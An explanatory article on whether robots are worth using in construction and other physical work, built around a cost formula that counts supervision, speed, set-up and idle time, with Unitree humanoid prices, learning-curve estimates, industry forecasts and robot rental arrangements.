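# Robot costs and the automation of construction and other physical work

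## What makes it worthwhile to replace a physical worker with a robot?

A robot is a programmable machine that does physical work by moving itself, its tools or the things around it. General Motors installed the first industrial robot in 1961 to handle hot metal castings at a plant in New Jersey, and robots have been used mainly in factories ever since. According to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR 2026), the industry's trade body, factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, and the number in use reached a record 5 million. Building sites have very few, although Japanese contractors such as Shimizu and Obayashi were already developing site robots in the late 1980s to cope with a shortage of workers. Bricklayers, plasterers and electricians still do most of their work by hand.

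Replacing a worker with a robot makes sense only if the robot can do the task at all, do it reliably for hours without someone stepping in, and do it more cheaply than a person would. A video of a robot hanging a door shows that it can do the task, but not how often it drops a door or what the day's work cost. People who plan automation usually distinguish only between technical and economic feasibility, and *Using Mobile AR for Rapid Feasibility Analysis for Deployment of Robots* (2025), a study of a planning tool for people new to robots, cites research in which economic feasibility often mattered more. But technical feasibility covers both doing a task once and doing it reliably, and a robot that can do the first may be far from doing the second.

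In *Models Matter* (November 2026), Voigt and Haddadin tested robot arms on 22 tasks that involved pushing plugs, keys and sockets into place, with gaps of a millimetre or less between the parts. When the arms learned by trial and error with standard algorithms, the best set-up succeeded on 46.2% of attempts on average, even with the better algorithm picked for each task. The arms could therefore do many of the tasks, but not reliably. A different method, which started from a built-in description of how parts press, bend and stick on contact, solved all 22. Voigt and Haddadin then tried this method on four assembly jobs that manufacturers mostly gave to trained people. Only one step failed in at least 50 complete runs of each job.

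Cost becomes worth discussing only at that point. The arms worked at about a quarter of human speed, and Voigt and Haddadin estimated that they cost $12 to do as much work as a person does in an hour. That is below assembly wages in the high-wage countries they examined, but slightly too expensive in China and Mexico. The arms were fixed to benches and the parts were clamped in positions specified to the robot beforehand, conditions very different from those on a building site.

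### Tasks, trades and machines

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and a robot usually takes over only some of them. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) puts the average at 18.5 tasks per occupation, with just under four smaller activities in each task. When a plumber hangs pipes from a concrete ceiling, for example, a drilling robot can make the holes, but somebody still has to wheel it around the floor, fix the hangers, and lift and join the pipes, so the trade is only partly automated and the plumber still has a job.

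Robots may well continue to leave part of a job to people because of the cost of full automation. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* models AI systems in which each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so going from partial to full automation can cost orders of magnitude more than partial automation did. Firms in the model that adopt a system typically automate most of a task and leave a small remainder to people. The model covers AI in general and leaves out the mechanical problems of robots. Still, there is no obvious reason why the last difficult part of a physical job, such as the corner of a room, would be cheaper to automate than the last few difficult cases in software.

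When only some tasks are automated, many costs of employing people do not fall in proportion. *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (2026) gives the example of a factory that automates 70% of its tasks and still needs break rooms, parking, comfortable air, shift schedules and safety rules for the people who do the other 30%. It estimates that a factory can drop these only once robots do 90% to 98% of the tasks, depending on the industry. Similarly, a building site needs its scaffolding, hoist and toilets as long as one trade is on site. A contractor who automates part of a trade therefore saves little besides hours of labour, and benefits from that saving only by finding other work for those hours or running a smaller crew.

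Robots vary widely in the work they can do. A fixed industrial arm is a jointed arm mounted on a floor or bench that repeats a programmed movement on parts that arrive in the same place each time. A wheeled mobile robot carries loads or sensors across a floor, and some have an arm on top. An autonomous digger is an excavator with sensors and a computer that does some or all of the driver's work. Single-task construction robots do one job on building sites, such as drilling ceilings or tying reinforcing steel.

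*Perception-and-action system for humanoid robot task execution in construction* (2026) gives two reasons to use humanoids, which have two arms and a roughly human form, in construction. People build stairs, ladders, scaffolding and tools to human dimensions, and a humanoid could do a series of tasks where a single-task robot does one. A machine that drills in the morning and carries boards in the afternoon also spreads its price over more working hours. However, the paper warns that putting a humanoid straight onto a site would be inefficient, and unsafe for the robot and the workers around it.

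### The cost formula

To compare a robot with a worker one needs the cost of the same amount of work from each. For the robot, a simple formula does most of the job:

C = [(P/L + M)/H + w/n] / s

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the illustration below |
|---|---|---|
| P | system price: the robot plus tools, sensors, installation, programming and safety measures | $100,000 |
| L | life of the system in years | 5 |
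| M | yearly upkeep | $10,000 |
| H | hours of use a year | 2,000 |
| w | hourly cost of a worker to the employer | $50 |
| n | supervision ratio: robots per supervisor | 4 |
| s | relative speed: the robot's hourly output divided by a person's | 0.5 |
| C | cost of as much robot work as a person does in an hour | $55 |

P/L spreads the system price over the years of use. Adding M gives the yearly cost of owning the machine, and dividing by H gives the cost per hour of work. Adding w/n, each robot's share of the cost of the person who looks after it, gives the full cost of a robot-hour. Dividing by s, the robot's speed relative to a person's, gives C, the cost of having the robot do what a person does in an hour. A robot at half human speed needs two hours to do that work, so its cost doubles. The robot saves money when C is below w, the hourly cost of a worker.

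P is the system price, not the robot price, which covers only the machine. The hourly cost of a worker, w, includes benefits as well as wages. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) put the average cost of an hour's work in the construction industry at $51.23 in March 2026, of which $35.54 was wages and $15.69 was benefits such as insurance, paid leave and social security. That average includes managers and office staff. For the wider group of building, mining, farming and forestry occupations in private industry, the figure was $46.21, so $50 is a fair round number for a site worker, though it may slightly overstate the savings from a robot.

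The supervision ratio, or number of robots per supervisor, deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. In the robot-training experiments of *Zetta-RSR* (2026), one operator looked after four robots while they collected 600 recorded attempts in six to seven hours. *Zetta-RSR* counts all of the operator's time as labour, including when no robot needed help. This is also the right way to count labour on a work site, since supervisors are paid while they wait for something to go wrong.

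As a rule of thumb, the trade publication The Robot Report suggests allowing for about 25% of the original labour to remain beside a robotic system. In its example, two robots in a food factory work three shifts and replace six operators, so each robot keeps pace with one operator. At that speed, 25% of the original labour is equivalent to one supervisor for every four robots. If the robots work at half speed, four of them do the work of two people, so one supervisor for the four is half of the original labour.

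Reliable figures for robot costs are scarce. *Human vs. Teleoperated Robots in Vineyard Management* (2025), a simulation study, puts the human labour cost of one job at about $59.60, based on 3.77 hours at $15.81 an hour, Virginia's minimum rate for seasonal farm labour. It gives no matching figure for the robot because that would require the capital cost (P), write-off period (L), maintenance rate (M) and share of time in use (H) from a real deployment.

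Leaving terms out of the calculation makes robots look very cheap. RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts rapid technological disruption, estimates about 25 cents an hour for a future robot that costs $10,000 over its lifetime and works 22 hours a day for five years. The division is correct, but it amounts to assuming that the robot needs no upkeep or supervision, works as fast as a person, and is used for roughly 8,000 hours a year.

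### An illustration

The values in the table are round numbers for illustration and do not describe any particular product. The robot costs $40,000, and setting it up at one site costs another $60,000. Spread over five years, the total is $20,000 a year, and upkeep at 10% of the system price adds $10,000. If the robot runs 2,000 hours a year, about one shift a day, that comes to $15 an hour. One $50-an-hour supervisor for four robots adds $12.50 to each, so a robot-hour costs $27.50. A robot working at half human speed needs two hours to do what a person does in one, so the same work costs $55 with the robot and $50 with the worker.

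In the same case, the contractor pays $120,000 a year for four robots and $100,000 for one supervisor. Together they produce the output of two workers who would have cost $200,000, so the contractor is $20,000 a year worse off.

Since the supervisor earns a wage too, w appears on both sides of the comparison. Setting C equal to w and solving gives the break-even wage, the hourly cost at which robot and worker come out even:

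break-even wage = [(P/L + M)/H] / (s − 1/n)

In the illustration, the break-even wage is $15 divided by 0.25, or $60, if the supervisor's pay rises along with the worker's. If s, the robot's speed relative to a person's, is no larger than 1/n, where n is the number of robots per supervisor, there is no break-even wage, however cheap robots become. For example, four robots at a quarter of human speed do one person's work. If they need one person to watch them, the contractor has replaced a worker with a supervisor and bought four machines as well.

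Voigt and Haddadin's $12 figure assumes no supervisor and no upkeep. It spreads the price of a $60,000 arm over 20,000 hours, which gives $3 an hour, and divides that by a relative speed of 0.25. Leaving out the supervisor is defensible on their benches, where the arms ran without human help. With one supervisor at $50 an hour for every four such arms, the figure rises to $62.

How C depends on price, speed, hours and supervision needs separate treatment. The formula leaves out several factors, which don't all affect the result in the same direction.

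Interest is the simplest of these. A buyer either pays interest on borrowed money or gives up what their own money could have earned elsewhere. At 8% a year, paying off $100,000 over five years takes about $25,000 a year instead of the formula's $20,000, which raises C from $55 to about $60. Reselling the machine at the end would offset some of that. Electricity hardly matters for a small arm. Voigt and Haddadin measured about 80 kilojoules for a hundred insertions, including the computers, which costs well under a cent. Fuel for an excavator does matter.

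Failures raise the cost. The term w/n covers the supervisor who steps in, but not the work the robot has to repeat or the material it spoils. If one piece in twenty is worthless and the robot has to make it again, C rises to about $58 before materials. Robots can also damage other things. In one set of Voigt and Haddadin's trial-and-error runs, the arms damaged or destroyed 31 objects. For this reason, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends counting cost per success, including failed attempts, resets, tool changes and maintenance. It also warns that leaving out human effort makes a robot look more autonomous than it is.

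C does not include the effects of the robot's work quality, which can make the robot more or less worthwhile. A robot that drills every hole where the digital plan has it saves later trades from correcting mistakes, while one that leaves a rough wall for a plasterer to go over again adds to the cost. Injuries that the robot prevents also count in its favour, but only in part, because the labour cost figures already include employers' insurance against them.

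For construction, the largest cost the illustration leaves out is probably moving the robot. A factory pays for installation and programming once and then runs the robot in the same spot for years. A contractor pays for some of that again at every new building, and the robot does no work while it is being transported or waiting to be set up. If each move costs $5,000 and the robot moves four times a year, moving adds $20,000 a year to the $30,000 in the illustration. C then rises from $55 to $75 even if the robot still works its full 2,000 hours, which it probably would not.

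## How far have robot prices fallen, and how much further can they go?

Robots are much cheaper than they were, but average prices also reflect changes in the kinds of robots being sold. Industrial arms improved while their average price dropped, so the average understates how much cheaper a comparable arm has become. For humanoids, the average overstates the fall because the typical model on sale is now smaller.

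### Industrial arms

The price series that economists usually cite comes from Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels's *Robots at Work* (2018), a study of how robots affected productivity in rich countries. Across six of those countries, the average price of an industrial robot fell by about half between 1990 and 2005, or roughly 4.5% a year. Adjusted for improvements in the robots' quality, it fell by about four-fifths, or 10% a year.

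That series stops in 2005, and the market has changed a lot since. About 5 million industrial robots are now in use, more than double the number seven years ago, according to the IFR. Chinese factories took 59% of the new robots in 2025, and Chinese makers supplied 55% of those. China also became a net exporter of industrial robots for the first time that year, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector*. Competition from Chinese makers has probably pushed prices down further. But industrial arms range from small bench machines to ones that swing car bodies, so a single average price is of little use to a buyer. The bench arms in Voigt and Haddadin's assembly tests cost $60,000, about five times the starting price of China's best-known humanoid.

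### Humanoids

Unitree Robotics, a Hangzhou company that began with four-legged robots, is one of the two largest sellers of humanoids. It published their prices and production costs in its stock-market prospectus (宇树科技, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书*, 2026), which is the source of the figures below. Gross margin is the share of the price left after the cost of making the robot.

| | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
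|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids sold | 5 | 410 | 3,551 |
| Average price (yuan) | 593,400 | 260,700 | 167,600 |
| Average cost to make (yuan) | 73,200 | 82,300 | 62,200 |
| Gross margin | 87.7% | 68.4% | 62.9% |

The average price fell from $86,000 to $24,300, at about 6.9 yuan to the dollar. It then steadied, and was 166,400 yuan (about $24,100) for the whole of 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*.

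The price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72% from 2023 to 2025, while the cost of making one fell by only 15%. But 2023 is a poor starting point, because the five robots sold that year went for eight times what they cost to make, when hardly any other company had a humanoid to sell. Between 2024 and 2025 the average price dropped by 93,100 yuan and the average cost by 20,100 yuan. Lower manufacturing costs therefore account for about a fifth of that price drop, and the rest came from a cut in Unitree's margin.

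Part of the fall in cost comes from a shift to smaller robots. In 2023 Unitree's only humanoid was the H1, which is 180 cm tall and weighs 47 kg. The G1, on sale since May 2024, is 132 cm tall and weighs 35 kg, and the R1, from July 2025, is 123 cm tall and weighs 25 kg. In its prospectus, Unitree attributes its lower average price to this shift, cheaper production and a price cut in 2025.

The price of a single model, the G1, has fallen by a good deal less than 72%. The basic version went on sale for less than 100,000 yuan and now starts at 85,000 ($12,300), a drop of at most 15%. Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki (2026), in *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics*, report a steeper cut of roughly half, from over $50,000 to $27,300 within 12 to 18 months, apparently for a better-equipped G1. They have also heard of some deals well under $20,000. They estimate that Unitree still keeps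 67% of the $27,300, which would put the robot's cost at about $9,000. That matches the 62,200 yuan in the prospectus, so the estimate looks sound.

Unitree could keep cutting prices for a while by accepting a lower margin. Cheng's *What is the secret behind Unitree's high gross margins?* reports gross margins of about 30% at UBTech and 43% at Dobot, two listed Chinese rivals. If Unitree accepted 30% on a robot that costs 62,200 yuan to make, it would charge about 89,000 yuan, 47% less than its average price in 2025. But it can make that cut only once, and the margin also pays for research, which took 19% of Unitree's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Its overall gross margin had already fallen from 58.4% in the first quarter of 2026 to 50.6% in the third, according to Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026).

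### What the cheapest models cannot do

The cheapest Unitree humanoid, the R1 Air, starts at 29,900 yuan ($4,300). Comparable machines from outside China cost between $30,000 and more than $130,000, according to *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* (Zhang, 2026). A $4,300 robot that could do a labourer's work would pay for itself within weeks, but the R1 Air cannot do that work.

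Owners cannot write software for the R1 Air or the standard versions of the R1 and G1. These robots walk, run, dance and respond to built-in commands. Anyone who wants to teach the robot a job has to buy a developer version, so the standard G1's $12,300 price is a poor guide to what a G1 that could do useful work would cost.

Strength is the other limit. Unitree's three-fingered hand holds about 500 grams and its five-fingered hand about 4.5 kg, while a sheet of plasterboard weighs around 20 kg. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the first G1s could hold 2 kg at arm's length for only a few seconds before the motors had to cool down, though Unitree has since improved the motors. Unitree's full-size H2, released in October 2025, weighs 70 kg, twice as much as a G1. A robot that carries building materials would have to be closer in size to the H2, with bigger joints, and joints account for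 most of the cost.

### What goes into a humanoid

Each joint has an actuator, a unit that combines a motor, a gearbox and usually the electronics that control them. A humanoid has 25 to 35 actuators, according to *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a study by the German consultancy Roland Berger. Knuhtsen and colleagues put actuators at 50% to 70% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. Roland Berger projects that in 2035 body actuators will account for $4,000 of the $11,000 parts cost of a full-size robot, or about 36%, with the hands counted separately. The two shares differ partly because there is no agreed definition of which parts count as actuators.

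Some parts are expensive because they are hard to make, and the magnets are expensive because of the metals in them:

- A planetary roller screw turns a motor's rotation into a straight push, much as a car jack does. Threaded rollers between the screw and its nut spread the load over many lines of contact, which lets a thin rod carry the weight of a leg. The threads of the screw, the rollers and the nut all have to match within a few thousandths of a millimetre, so makers grind them slowly on specialised machines.
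- A six-axis force sensor sits in a wrist or ankle and measures push along three directions and twist around three. Makers fix tiny strain gauges to a precisely machined piece of metal, then calibrate each sensor individually.
- A hand packs many of the robot's smallest actuators into its tightest space. Unitree's five-fingered hand has 20 movable joints and 94 touch sensors.
- The magnets in compact motors contain neodymium, and usually some dysprosium or terbium, rare-earth metals that keep a magnet from weakening when it gets hot.

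Bain & Company, a US consultancy, estimated that roller screws and six-axis force sensors together make up about 40% of production cost (Qian, 2025, *Humanoid Robots' Production Costs to Drop 70% Over Next Decade, Report Says*). Roller screws are parts of actuators, so Bain's 40% overlaps with the other shares.

Unitree's robots are cheap largely because their joints avoid the parts that are hardest to make. Every joint needs gears to turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement that a knee, for example, requires. Many makers use strain-wave gears, in which a thin, flexible steel cup bends as it turns inside a rigid ring. These can multiply a motor's force a hundredfold in a small space, but they take about 13 steps to make. Unitree instead uses a bigger motor and a simple planetary gearbox that multiplies the force less than twentyfold. Many suppliers can cut such gears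 on ordinary machines, and Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate the saving at up to 80%. The drawback is that the motor runs hotter, because it has to supply more of the force itself.

Unitree also makes its own motors, gears and hands, and uses many of the same components in its humanoids and its four-legged robots. Materials still made up 80% of its production costs in the first nine months of 2025, and factory labour only 8%. Automating its assembly line would therefore save little, and further falls in cost have to come mainly from cheaper parts.

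### The learning curve

Parts get cheaper when factories make more of them. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by a regular percentage each time the total number built doubled, and the same pattern has since turned up in many manufactured goods. As a formula:

C = C₀ × (1 − r)^d, where d = log₂(N/N₀)

C₀ is the unit cost when makers have produced N₀ units in all, C is the unit cost once they have produced N, r is the learning rate, and d is the number of times total production has doubled. With a learning rate of 15%, the cost falls to 85% of its starting level after one doubling, 72% after two, and 52% after four. Halving the cost takes log(0.5)/log(0.85), or about 4.3 doublings, which brings total production to about 19 times N₀.

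Unitree's four-legged robots fit this pattern. The average cost of making one fell from 22,300 yuan in 2022 to 12,100 in the first nine months of 2025, according to Zhang. Total sales since the start of 2022 rose from about 2,400 to about 30,600, or 3.7 doublings, so the cost fell about 15% per doubling. Including robots sold before 2022 would reduce the number of doublings and raise the rate. The mix of models also changed, so 15% is a rough figure.

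For Unitree's humanoids, the same calculation gives a fall in cost of about 8% per doubling of total sales. Between 2024 and September 2025, their total sales rose from 415 to nearly 4,000, or 3.3 doublings, and their cost fell by only 24%, even though the robots were getting smaller. One likely reason is that the humanoids use motors and other parts from Unitree's four-legged robots, which the company had already made in quantity, so it had already made the easy savings on those parts.

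The learning curve depends on the total number ever made, so costs can fall much faster for a young product than for an old one. Factories have bought at least 5 million industrial arms, and the IFR expects them to install 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At that pace the total will not double before the early 2030s, so if each doubling cuts costs by 15%, an arm would be only about 15% cheaper by then. According to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint, cited by Z Finance, Unitree had sold 5,632 humanoids by the end of 2025 and shipped more than 7,000 in the first half of 2026, so its total more than doubled in six months.

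The next halving is harder because it would take a 19-fold rise from Unitree's roughly 12,600 humanoids, to about 240,000, and it is not clear who would buy them. According to Counterpoint, entertainment, research and the recording of training data took over 60% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, while manufacturing took about 13% and warehouses and logistics about 5%. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated in June 2026 that somewhat more than 250 Unitree humanoids were doing paid work. Demand from laboratories and stage shows got the industry to its first tens of thousands of robots, but going far beyond that probably requires customers who buy robots to save money. Most of those customers are waiting for better robots as well as cheaper ones.

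### Two forecasts of the cost of a humanoid

Qian reported in November 2025 that Bain expected the parts for a humanoid to cost $10,000 to $20,000 by 2035, down from $40,000 to $50,000. The forecast rested partly on an analogy with electric and hybrid cars, whose parts had become 50% to 60% cheaper over a decade. Bain expected roller screws and force sensors to become 70% to 80% cheaper as more companies made them. These make up about 40% of the cost of parts, so they would account for roughly 30 percentage points of the overall 60% to 70% fall. The remaining parts would have to become cheaper by half to two-thirds. They include the chips, batteries and cooling systems, which Bain expected to take five to ten years to improve greatly.

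Bain also assumed sales of 6 million humanoids a year by 2035. If makers had built about 20,000 by the time of the forecast and build around 15 million by 2035, cumulative production doubles nine or ten times, and Bain's forecast requires a learning rate of only 9% to 12%. That rate is cautious compared with the 15% for Unitree's four-legged robots, but the assumed volume is bold. If makers build 600,000 by 2035 instead of 15 million, a learning rate of 10% lowers the cost by only about 40%.

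Unitree's average cost of about $9,000 was already below Bain's range for 2035 when the forecast came out, mostly because the robots are different. Bain's forecast was for a machine with roller screws and force sensors, while Unitree's best-selling humanoid is the size of a child. The forecast still matters for construction, which needs a robot closer to Bain's.

Roland Berger expects a full-size humanoid of 65 to 80 kg to sell for $20,000 to $30,000 in 2035, and a compact one of 30 to 40 kg for $8,000 to $10,000. The G1 is in the compact class and starts at $12,300, so its price would have to fall only another 20% to 35% in nine years to match the forecast. The forecast for large robots is harder to meet. Roland Berger says that actuators and other critical systems must become 50% to 90% cheaper before companies can use humanoids commercially, and that designs will not settle until about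 2028 or 2029.

Roland Berger's parts list implies production of 30 million robots in 2035, about 50 times the number of industrial robots that factories installed in 2025 and up to three times the number Bain expected in its optimistic case. The list puts parts at $11,000 for each large robot and $3,900 for each small one, and the worldwide total at $223 billion, which works out to 15 million robots of each kind. The list comes from Roland Berger's optimistic scenario, and the market in its baseline scenario is less than half as large. Both consultancies also advise companies that may invest in robots, which is a reason to treat the figures as scenarios rather than predictions.

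### What could slow the fall

Learning curves describe costs at the factory, and trade barriers may keep buyers outside China from benefiting as those costs fall. The United States raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100%. The same rate on a $27,300 G1 would raise its price to $54,600, about what it was before the recent cuts. Roland Berger reports that trade restrictions already make some critical components two to three times as expensive, and that US technology rules could shut Chinese suppliers out of 13 kinds of component. A Western maker that had to avoid Chinese parts would start again with high costs, because its suppliers would be small and their production runs short.

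Rare earths are a similar problem further up the supply chain. China refines nearly all of the world's dysprosium and terbium, and in April 2025 it began to require export licences for both metals and for magnets that contain them. A robot maker can use weaker magnets, but then needs larger, heavier motors to produce the same force. Unitree's approach of big motors and simple gears depends on strong magnets more than most, so it suits Unitree, which is based in Hangzhou, better than it would suit an American competitor.

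Cheap parts may also wear out sooner. Roland Berger found that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in volume use, so a robot that works for five years would need at least five sets. It also says the long-term wear of bearings in walking robots is unproven. The cost formula divides a robot's price by its years of service, so a $12,000 robot that lasts two years costs $6,000 a year, the same as a $30,000 robot that lasts five.

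## What does an hour of useful robot work cost?

Robots have become much cheaper, but the cost of their work falls more slowly because the robot is a small part of it. In the base case, a $100,000 system runs 2,000 hours a year at half human speed, with one $50-an-hour supervisor for every four robots. A human-equivalent hour, meaning as much work as a person does in an hour, then costs $55. The supervisor accounts for $25 of that, the robot and its upkeep for $12, and tools, installation, programming and safety measures, with their upkeep, for $18.

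Halving the robot's price therefore saves $6. The table below changes one input at a time and keeps upkeep at 10% of the system price. The last column gives the break-even wage.

| Change to the base case | Cost per human-equivalent hour | Break-even wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | $55 | $60 |
| Robot at half price ($20,000) | $49 | $48 |
| Set-up at half price ($30,000) | $46 | $42 |
| Free robot | $43 | $36 |
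| Eight robots per supervisor | $42.50 | $40 |
| 4,000 hours a year | $40 | $30 |
| Full human speed | $27.50 | $20 |
| System lasts 2.5 years | $75 | $100 |
| 1,000 hours a year | $85 | $120 |

Even a free robot would save only $7 an hour compared with a worker who costs $50 an hour. Speed has the largest effect because a faster robot spreads every other cost, including the supervisor's, over more work. Half-price robots working two shifts, with one supervisor for every eight robots, would cost $24.50 per human-equivalent hour, only a little less than robots that improved only in speed.

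The gain from a second shift is uncertain, because the table assumes that the system lasts five years however many hours it runs. If it wears out after 10,000 hours instead, doubling the hours lowers the cost only to $50.

### Set-up and upkeep

In the base case, the robot is 40% of the system price, which is probably too high. According to Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter, the price of a robot has historically been well under half the cost of deploying it. Lanpdt's *Industrial Robot Integration*, a supplier's guide, puts the arm and its controller at 25% to 35% of the cost of a factory installation, and the gripper or other tool on the end of the arm at another 10% to 20%. In Inbolt's *What are Integration Costs?*, Zane Michael, a director at the robot maker Yaskawa Motoman, gives the rule of thumb that a system ready to produce parts costs four to six times as much as the robot. His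 company's smallest arm costs less than $20,000, but that price doesn't include a gripper, engineering or safety equipment.

These are vendors' rules of thumb, not measurements, but they all put the robot's share of the system's cost below the base case's 40%. If a system costs four to six times as much as its robot, a $40,000 robot requires a system costing $160,000 to $240,000. A human-equivalent hour then costs $67 to $83, even if upkeep stays at $10,000 a year. The multiple will probably grow as robots get cheaper, because cheaper robots don't reduce the cost of engineers' time or safety fences.

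Integration, the work of fitting a robot to a particular task and place, remains expensive partly because engineers often start from scratch. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of research on AI-controlled industrial robots, lists the lack of common integration standards as a practical obstacle. It also finds that high system cost remains a barrier to adoption, especially for small firms and short production runs.

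Robots that learn from examples need less programming, but someone has to collect the data. One way is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance while it records each movement. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026) estimates that the labour for an hour of usable data costs about $290 in North America (range $190 to $520), excluding the robot and the room. A Chinese supplier quoted about $117 for the full service. *PyRUA-DataFarm* also describes a cheaper method, in which an AI agent controls a simulated robot. With this method, the first hour of data for a task costs $107 on average and each further hour costs $81.

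These sums are small for one task. Understanding AI reports that the start-up Physical Intelligence used about eight hours of data to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, which would cost around $2,300 at the North American rate. Twenty such tasks would cost about $46,000, close to the whole set-up budget in the base case. But a company has to collect the data only once, and every robot that does the same tasks can use it, so the saving is largest for owners of many robots. *Physical AI* recommends spreading such one-time costs over all the robots and tasks that reuse the same control software.

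Some costs recur whenever the work changes. Understanding AI describes a robot from the Chinese company Galbot that picks boxes in a pharmaceutical warehouse and needs about five minutes of training for each new product. Training it on a thousand new products would take about 83 hours.

The base case may slightly overstate the cost of upkeep and supervision. *CostNav* (2025), which models the costs of delivery robots, draws on an estimate that yearly maintenance of a service robot costs 10% to 20% of its purchase price. For a $40,000 robot that is $4,000 to $8,000, against $10,000 in the base case, although the $10,000 also has to cover tools and sensors. By the same estimate, humanoids cost more to maintain if they need a specialised technician. *CostNav* bases its operator's pay on that of a US fleet administrator, about $24 an hour, or roughly $35 with benefits. A supervisor at that rate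 would bring the base case down to about $47. On a building site, though, the supervisor probably has to be able to finish the job when the robot can't, and so would need to be paid as a tradesperson.

### Checking the $12 estimate

Voigt and Haddadin estimate that their assembly arms cost $12 per human-equivalent hour, and theirs is one of the few estimates with published workings. The arm, including its gripper and controller, cost $30,000 in 2022. They multiplied this by 1.33 to cover mounting hardware, safety documents and consumables, to get $40,000. They then added $20,000 for set-up, half for about 100 hours of engineers' time and half for tooling, cables and contingencies. They spread the total of $60,000 over 20,000 hours of work.

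One arm running 24 hours a day produces about 75% of what a worker produces in an eight-hour shift. Voigt and Haddadin also estimate 150% to 200% for two arms, but they projected this from the speed of one arm and assumed no idle time.

Their system costs only twice as much as the robot, well below Michael's four to six times. They explain that the four jobs needed no cameras, custom tooling or purpose-built workstation. If the system cost five times as much as the robot, the estimate would be $30.

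The 20,000 hours are a bigger assumption. An arm that never stops reaches that total in a little over two years, but an arm working a single shift takes ten. If the factory stops making the product after five years of single shifts, the arm has worked only 10,000 hours and the cost doubles to $24 an hour. The estimate also leaves out upkeep. At 10% of the system price a year, upkeep would add just under $3 an hour if the arm runs around the clock, or $12 an hour on a single shift.

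Supervision matters most, because an arm takes four hours to do what a person does in one. With one $50-an-hour supervisor, the total cost of a human-equivalent hour falls below $50 only if the supervisor looks after at least six arms. With 20 arms, it is $22.

Whether one person could look after 20 arms depends on how often the arms fail, and the tests were too short to establish that. Even 50 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. In one of the four jobs, an arm assembles a gripper for bottling lines in 4 minutes 20 seconds, or about 330 grippers a day. At a 6% failure rate, each arm would fail about 20 times a day, and a supervisor with 20 arms would have to deal with about 400 failures. The real rate may be far lower, especially as the arms detect many errors and try again by themselves.

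The set-up cost also assumes a long production run. An engineer spent about eight hours guiding the arm by hand through 172 positions for the bottle gripper. At the $100 an hour that the budget implies, that cost $800, as much as paying a worker $50 an hour to assemble nearly 900 grippers. The other three jobs took between 15 and 90 minutes to teach. The $12 figure is plausible for a factory with dozens of arms and stable products, but would be a poor guide for a site where the work changes every week.

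### Idle time and rental

Construction robots are hard to keep busy. A ceiling-drilling robot can't start until the concrete is ready, and once the holes are done it sits idle until the next floor or building is ready. If the robot works 1,000 hours a year instead of 2,000, the base-case cost rises to $85 per human-equivalent hour. Moving it four times a year at $5,000 per move raises that to $125.

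Idle time adds more to the cost when the supervisor has to wait too. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by Understanding AI, said in July 2026 that Unitree's G1 humanoid works for five to 15 minutes before it needs ten minutes to cool down. At that rate, it works between a third and 60% of the time. If the robots in the base case needed the same breaks and the supervisor waited through them, a human-equivalent hour would cost $92 to $165.

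Renting moves some of these risks from the contractor to the company that owns the robot. Contracts vary, but the main types divide the risk roughly as follows:

| Contract | Who pays for idle time? | Who pays for breakdowns? | Who pays if the robot is slow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Contractor | Contractor, after the warranty | Contractor |
| Monthly rental | Contractor | Mostly the owner | Contractor |
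| Fee per hour of use | Owner | Owner | Contractor |
| Fee per hole, metre or finished job | Owner | Owner | Mostly the owner |

An owner who rents out a robot charges for taking on the risk, but can reduce that risk by sending the robot to several contractors in turn. In the base case, owning the machine costs $30,000 a year, or $15 for each of 2,000 hours. If a contractor with only 500 hours of work a year for the robot bought one, each human-equivalent hour would cost $145. Renting at $30 per robot-hour, double the owner's cost, would reduce that to $85. Buying would be cheaper above 1,000 hours a year.

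Ryan Cox, chief executive of the construction-robot company RIC Robotics, argues in Construction Magazine that contractors held back because buying a robot meant maintaining an unfamiliar machine, training staff, and hoping to use it enough to justify the purchase. He expects them to rent robots as they already rent cranes, and to judge them by the cost of the completed task. Cox has a commercial interest in the idea, but a contractor who pays by the task avoids having to guess how fast the robot will work and for how many hours.

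BuildOps' *Construction Robotics by the Numbers* reports the actual costs of one robot rental. A contractor needed to mark the positions of drywall partitions on the floors of a building. Two workers at $75 an hour each would have taken 348 hours and cost $52,229. HP's SitePrint, a small wheeled robot that prints the digital plan on the floor, did the job in 44 hours with one worker. The worker cost $3,276 and the rental and usage fees were $17,202, for a total of $20,478, or 61% less.

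Fees made up 84% of that bill, or about $390 for each hour of work. The robot was still far cheaper than the crew because it replaced 696 hours of labour with 44. The job cost $29 per hour of human work replaced, instead of $75. These figures come from a success story by a company that sells software to contractors, so other jobs may well have saved less. The work also involved only marking a floor, with no lifting or fitting. Still, it suggests that a fast machine that does one task can be worth a high price, while a slow general-purpose one is hard to justify even at a low price.

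### Payback claims

Sellers of robots often quote a payback period, the time a machine takes to earn back its price. The market research firm IDTechEx estimates that a humanoid bought in the United States in 2026 can pay for itself in about six months at high utilisation and 15 months at medium utilisation, according to EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output*. IDTechEx puts the average price of a humanoid at $114,700 in 2024 and expects it to fall to $37,000 by 2030. If the price falls at a steady rate, it will be about $79,000 in 2026. To pay for itself in six months, the robot would have to save $157,000 a year after running costs, about the cost of one and a half full-time workers at $50 an hour.

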